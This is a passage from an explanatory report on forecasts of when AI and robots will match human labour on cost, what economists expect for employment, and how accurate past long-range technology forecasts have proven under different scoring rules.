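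Respondents may have considered only whether machines could do the work, or assumed that capable machines would soon become cheap. That assumption is reasonable for much office work, because the price of running AI models falls quickly. It is much less reasonable for robots, whose cost depends on how fast their hands wear out, how many hours they are used and how many people must watch them.

AI researchers also have a poor record of judging which jobs are harder to automate. In 2016, respondents from North America expected machines to be able to replace surgeons in 41 years and AI researchers in 124. By 2023, the survey's forecast had moved earlier for AI researchers and later for surgeons. Both changes fit the rapid progress in software and slow progress in robot hands. Respondents in 2023 still expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing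 mathematical problem, but AI systems have since solved such problems.

### What economists expect after cost parity

Economists know more than AI researchers about how new technologies affect employment. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked both groups about AI progress by 2030 and its effects on the American economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper. According to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the sample included 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

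Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days, robots wash dishes as fast as people, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, so in the rapid scenario AI costs no more than people do today for most kinds of work.

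The average economist gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030. Economists were choosing the best overall match, so they don't necessarily expect all the robots in the moderate scenario. The scenarios on offer may also have raised their forecasts. Bouchard objected to the similar LEAP scenarios because even the slow one included robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Someone who expected less progress had no lower option.

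The economists expected modest effects. In the rapid scenario, they forecast that the economy would grow by 3.5% a year and that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. The wider group of experts forecast a similar fall and attributed about half of it, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. Most adults would therefore still be in the labour force 20 years after machines had become as cheap as people at most tasks.

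Comparative advantage, regulation and slow adoption could all produce that result. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that in nearly every department, still fewer than 10% of businesses use AI agents. LEAP's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, according to Portfolio, and workers often keep their jobs when AI assists them.

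The economists also relied on how earlier technologies spread, but none of those technologies could do most human work. Their forecasts varied much more under the rapid scenario than for the economy as a whole. Karger and colleagues find that disagreement about the long-run economy comes mainly from different views about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less from those about how quickly AI will improve. Even if these experts agreed on a date for cost parity, they would still disagree about how many people would be working afterwards.

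## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

It will be years or decades before anyone can check most current forecasts of cost parity. But people have published predictions of when new technologies would arrive for over a century, and researchers have scored many of the older ones for accuracy.

### Herbert Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, wrote in the 1960s that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. *This week in The History of AI* attributes the sentence to his book *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), while AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* attributes it to *The Shape of Automation* (1965). The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, but in 1985 machines still could not do all the work people can, and AI research had stalled.

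Simon was already too optimistic in a 1957 talk written with Allen Newell. According to University at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science*, they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 30 years after that deadline. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes another forecast from the talk, that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", which set no deadline by which the forecast could be proved wrong.

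Simon's twenty-year forecast was about capability. He treated cost as a separate question and gave no date for cost parity. In a 1960 essay about how companies would work in 1985, he argued from comparative advantage that people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest lead. He expected these to include work in rough, irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and face-to-face services.

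Simon's date was wrong, but his economic argument has held up much better. Robots still struggle in cluttered homes, while software does a growing share of office work. This only partly tests the argument, because he was describing an economy where machines could already do everything, which doesn't exist yet.

### What researchers found when they scored old forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale, and about 45% counted as accurate. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, explains that a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "a good prediction of innovation that has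 materialized".

The four best-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts to homes and widespread business use of computers. The four worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Two of the eight forecasts involved cost, but neither specified a price. Inexpensive worldwide communication was among the best and inexpensive missile defence among the worst.

About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967. This explanation fits the evidence from solar panels, but Albright proposed it after seeing the results.

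Kahn and Wiener were also overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, which is ambiguous. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds that work out at 17–83%. Muehlhauser reasons that they must have given each of the 100 innovations on their main list a better chance than that. If so, their forecasts came true about half as often as they expected.

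Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues used a much wider range of sources in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a related report that one of them wrote for the US Department of Defense. Analysts found 2,279 forecasts in 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and managed to check 1,055.

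Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 would count as successful if the event came between 2007 and 2013. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those for 11 years or more, even though the rule gave longer forecasts a wider margin. They removed forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so the 14% figure is weak evidence of accuracy at those horizons.

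Of the nine factors tested, only the horizon and the forecasting method made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts based on numerical trends were the most accurate about when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. That is a reason for caution about expert surveys on AI, which people mostly quote for their dates. Choosing a better method improves accuracy only to a limited extent, though. According to New Space Economy, the Defense Department report describes a failed attempt to build a model that predicted which forecasts would turn out to be right.

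Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources, one of them a novel, published mainly in the 1990s, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score how accurate they were. The average was 0.76, where 1 means entirely true. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Albright found a similar gap between information technology and everything else.

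By their generous standard, a forecast was entirely true if any technologically developed country had a system that had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use, however rare or expensive it was. A forecast of robot plumbers would therefore come true when one company sold one working robot for $10 million.

The list also contains forecasts that contradict each other. One was that an electromagnetic gun would be operating on an aircraft by 2020, and another was that no aircraft or ground vehicle would have such a gun. At most one can be right, so the average score for the whole list is a poor measure of how well any one forecaster did. Kott and Perconti also acknowledge that they did not count important technologies that all the forecasters missed.

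Parente and Anderson-Parente studied 18 forecasts about mental health care made in 1981. Thirty years later, 13 had proved correct. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so this is weak evidence of skill.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of a set of American predictions had come true or were coming true. Specialists in a field did no better than anyone else. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This suggests that forecasts of wages and employment after machines reach cost parity deserve less trust than forecasts of what machines will be able to do.

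### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | Horizon | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 33 years | Panel's average rating was good or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 years | Event came close to the predicted year | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | Event came close to the predicted year | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20–30 years | A working system existed by 2020 | 76% (average score) |
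| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 30 years | Prediction was correct in 2011 | 72% |
| Wise | Various | Fulfilled or in progress | Under 50% |

The rates of 14% and 76% are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose someone forecast in 1996 that armies would have a certain weapon by 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this forecast as a success. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because the weapon came 15 years early and their rule allows an error of only 30% of the forecast horizon, or about seven years in this case. Their rule is the better test for forecasts of cost parity, because the purpose of those forecasts is to predict a date.

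The next example uses ten invented forecasts. Three came true on time, two came true late, two partly came true, two were too vague to judge and one was wrong.

| Scoring rule | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Only forecasts that came true on time count, and vague ones are failures | 30% |
| Same, but leave out the vague ones | 38% |
| Same, with half credit for partly true forecasts | 50% |
| Same, with full credit for late ones | 75% |
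| Everything except the wrong one counts | 90% |

Vague forecasts are common. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a 1964 forecast that automation would advance by 2000 from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". He asks how many services count as many, and whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would qualify. A lenient judge could mark the forecast correct because of chess computers, while a strict one could mark it wrong because of the lack of household robots.

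The error in even a precise forecast can be measured in more than one way. Another of his examples is a 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual level was about 370, so the forecast was 3% too high. But the level was already about 327 in 1972, so the forecast overstated the increase by about a quarter.

Forecasters who score themselves tend to report high accuracy. The futurist who writes Hinesight puts his own and his colleagues' accuracy at about 67%, and reports that Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% of his predictions were exactly right and only 3% wrong. He adds that Albright's results cast doubt on these figures. The futurists may still have scored themselves fairly, because their predictions were different from those Albright assessed and may have been easier.

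The verdict also depends on whose predictions are scored. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *The track record of futurists seems … fine* relies on the research group Arb's review of predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The programmer Dan Luu scored a different group of well-known futurists by stricter standards and found that most were rarely right.

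Strict deadlines can make a forecaster look less accurate than they were. State of AI Report's *Predictions* cites its 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single AI model. It counted as a miss a year later and then came true. State of AI Report defends the strict rule because a forecast with no deadline can never count as a miss. But a year or two late would be an excellent result for a forecast made 30 years ahead, so scores should also record how far off each date was.

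### Accuracy at 5, 10 and 25 years

Muehlhauser concluded that past forecasts made at least ten years ahead provide very little evidence about how far to trust such forecasts. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, which are needed to judge their success rates. Someone whose predictions come true half the time did well if they were 50% sure of each one, but very badly if they were 90% sure. There is also usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so nobody can tell whether the questions were hard. Many forecasters had little reason to be careful because they did not expect anyone to check their predictions.

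Muehlhauser also commissioned a new study. Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts Final Report* collected 769 forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found 761 of them usable. Muehlhauser found the results hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) avoids several of these problems. The researchers asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for the probability of certain events within 5, 10 and 25 years. In both years they asked which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons, and in 1997 they also asked which borders would change.

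They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The table compares the forecasters with someone who gave every country the average rate of change for that period.

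| Horizon | Nuclear, experts | Nuclear, others | Nuclear, average rate | Borders, experts | Borders, others | Borders, average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Errors grew with time, but the forecasters still had some skill after 25 years. Nuclear experts had about half the error of the average-rate method, even though that method had the advantage of using rates calculated from the actual outcomes, which nobody could have known in advance. The experts gave an average probability of 72% to changes that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that did not.

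The error of border-change forecasts was a third lower than the average-rate method's at 5 years ahead, but only about an eighth lower at 25 years. Experts on borders did no better than other forecasters at any horizon.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear weapons may be easier to forecast because the engineering requirements are well understood. That could favour forecasts of machine costs too, but the evidence is thin. The experts' success depends heavily on India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only countries on the list that declared themselves nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects, such as national borders, to give forecasters a fair chance, and AI has changed much faster than those borders.

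They also extrapolated the growth in errors beyond 25 years. On that projection, just after 50 years, forecasts of border changes become no better than always answering 50%, while the nuclear forecasts stay better for a century. Always answering 50% is a low standard, because on the 25-year border questions it scores 0.25, and giving every change a probability of zero would have scored a better 0.23.

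The 1997 group forecast the chance that anyone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 50 and 100 years, but these forecasts can't be fully scored until 2047 and 2097. Nuclear experts gave a 40% chance over a century and other forecasters gave 42%, so even if the experts are better forecasters, relying on them would barely change the estimate.

Other records of accuracy by horizon are hard to interpret. Open Philanthropy had scored 743 of its own predictions by March 2022 and found no clear relationship between accuracy and horizon, but staff chose what to predict and may have picked easier questions for longer horizons. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found too many such complications in data from forecasting websites to draw a confident conclusion. TechCast, a project that forecasts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries, reports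 average errors of one to three years at a ten-year horizon. Kott and Perconti note, however, that the scoring apparently relied on experts' opinions of whether adoption had reached that level.

None of these studies scores technology forecasts that gave both dates and probabilities and looked 25 years or more ahead. Kahn and Wiener gave a deadline but no separate probability for each innovation. Tetlock's forecasters gave probabilities, but mostly on political questions. Farmer and Lafond tested cost trends over longer periods, but they calculated those forecasts afterwards from old data. Forecasts for dates such as 2192 or 2300 therefore have no comparable track record.

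### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Short-range forecasts of AI are much easier to check. In a survey by the newsletter AI Digest, 421 people forecast the values of several measures at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
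| Fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

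The forecasters predicted results on tests of ability well. They were almost exactly right on research problems and mathematics, too high on software, and too low on cybersecurity and computer use. They did much worse on revenue, which was nearly twice their forecast. Part of the error arose because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. The true revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and it would have reached about $22 billion with the growth they expected. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected.

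The survey's respondents were less successful with probabilities. They were asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its official risk ratings for cybersecurity, biological and other weapons, and AI acting on its own. Their median probabilities were 60%, 30% and 65%, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge the respondents' forecasting skill.

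Most of these forecasters found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were not a neutral group. Yet even they underestimated revenue. Revenue is the survey's closest measure of economic usefulness, but it does not show whether AI did the work for less than a person would have cost.

Results for 2026 are incomplete. Progress has already outpaced Ajeya Cotra's January forecasts for software engineering and Rodney Brooks's forecast for the spread of Waymo's taxis, but two examples are too few to judge the year's forecasts overall.

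### Too early or too late?

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too early as too late, so there is no general correction to apply. However, some kinds of forecast do seem to err more often in one direction.

Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, reviewed Kahn and Wiener's list and found that they had expected too much change in materials, transport, medicines and daily life. Electronics was the only area in which someone extending past trends from 1966 would have expected too little change. Kay also noted that automated grocery stores were technically feasible by 1998 but people did not want them.

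Simon and car industry executives, who predicted self-driving cars, both gave dates that were too early, but forecasts of measured quantities have often been too cautious. Solar costs fell much faster than official models projected, and spending on AI training was much higher than superforecasters expected. This may be because a complete system, such as a self-driving car, needs many parts to work together, while a cost trend can continue as long as somebody keeps finding improvements. These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, so the pattern may be weaker than it looks.

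Forecasts of human-level AI have a poor reputation. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected many of them and found that experts' dates resembled those of non-experts, and those in earlier predictions that had already failed. This is a good reason not to trust a date just because an expert gave it, but weaker evidence that such dates are usually too early.

No machine can yet do every kind of human work, so every forecast of such a machine whose date has passed was too early. This would be true even if most forecasters had chosen dates that were far too late, because a forecast can't be shown to be too late until the event happens.
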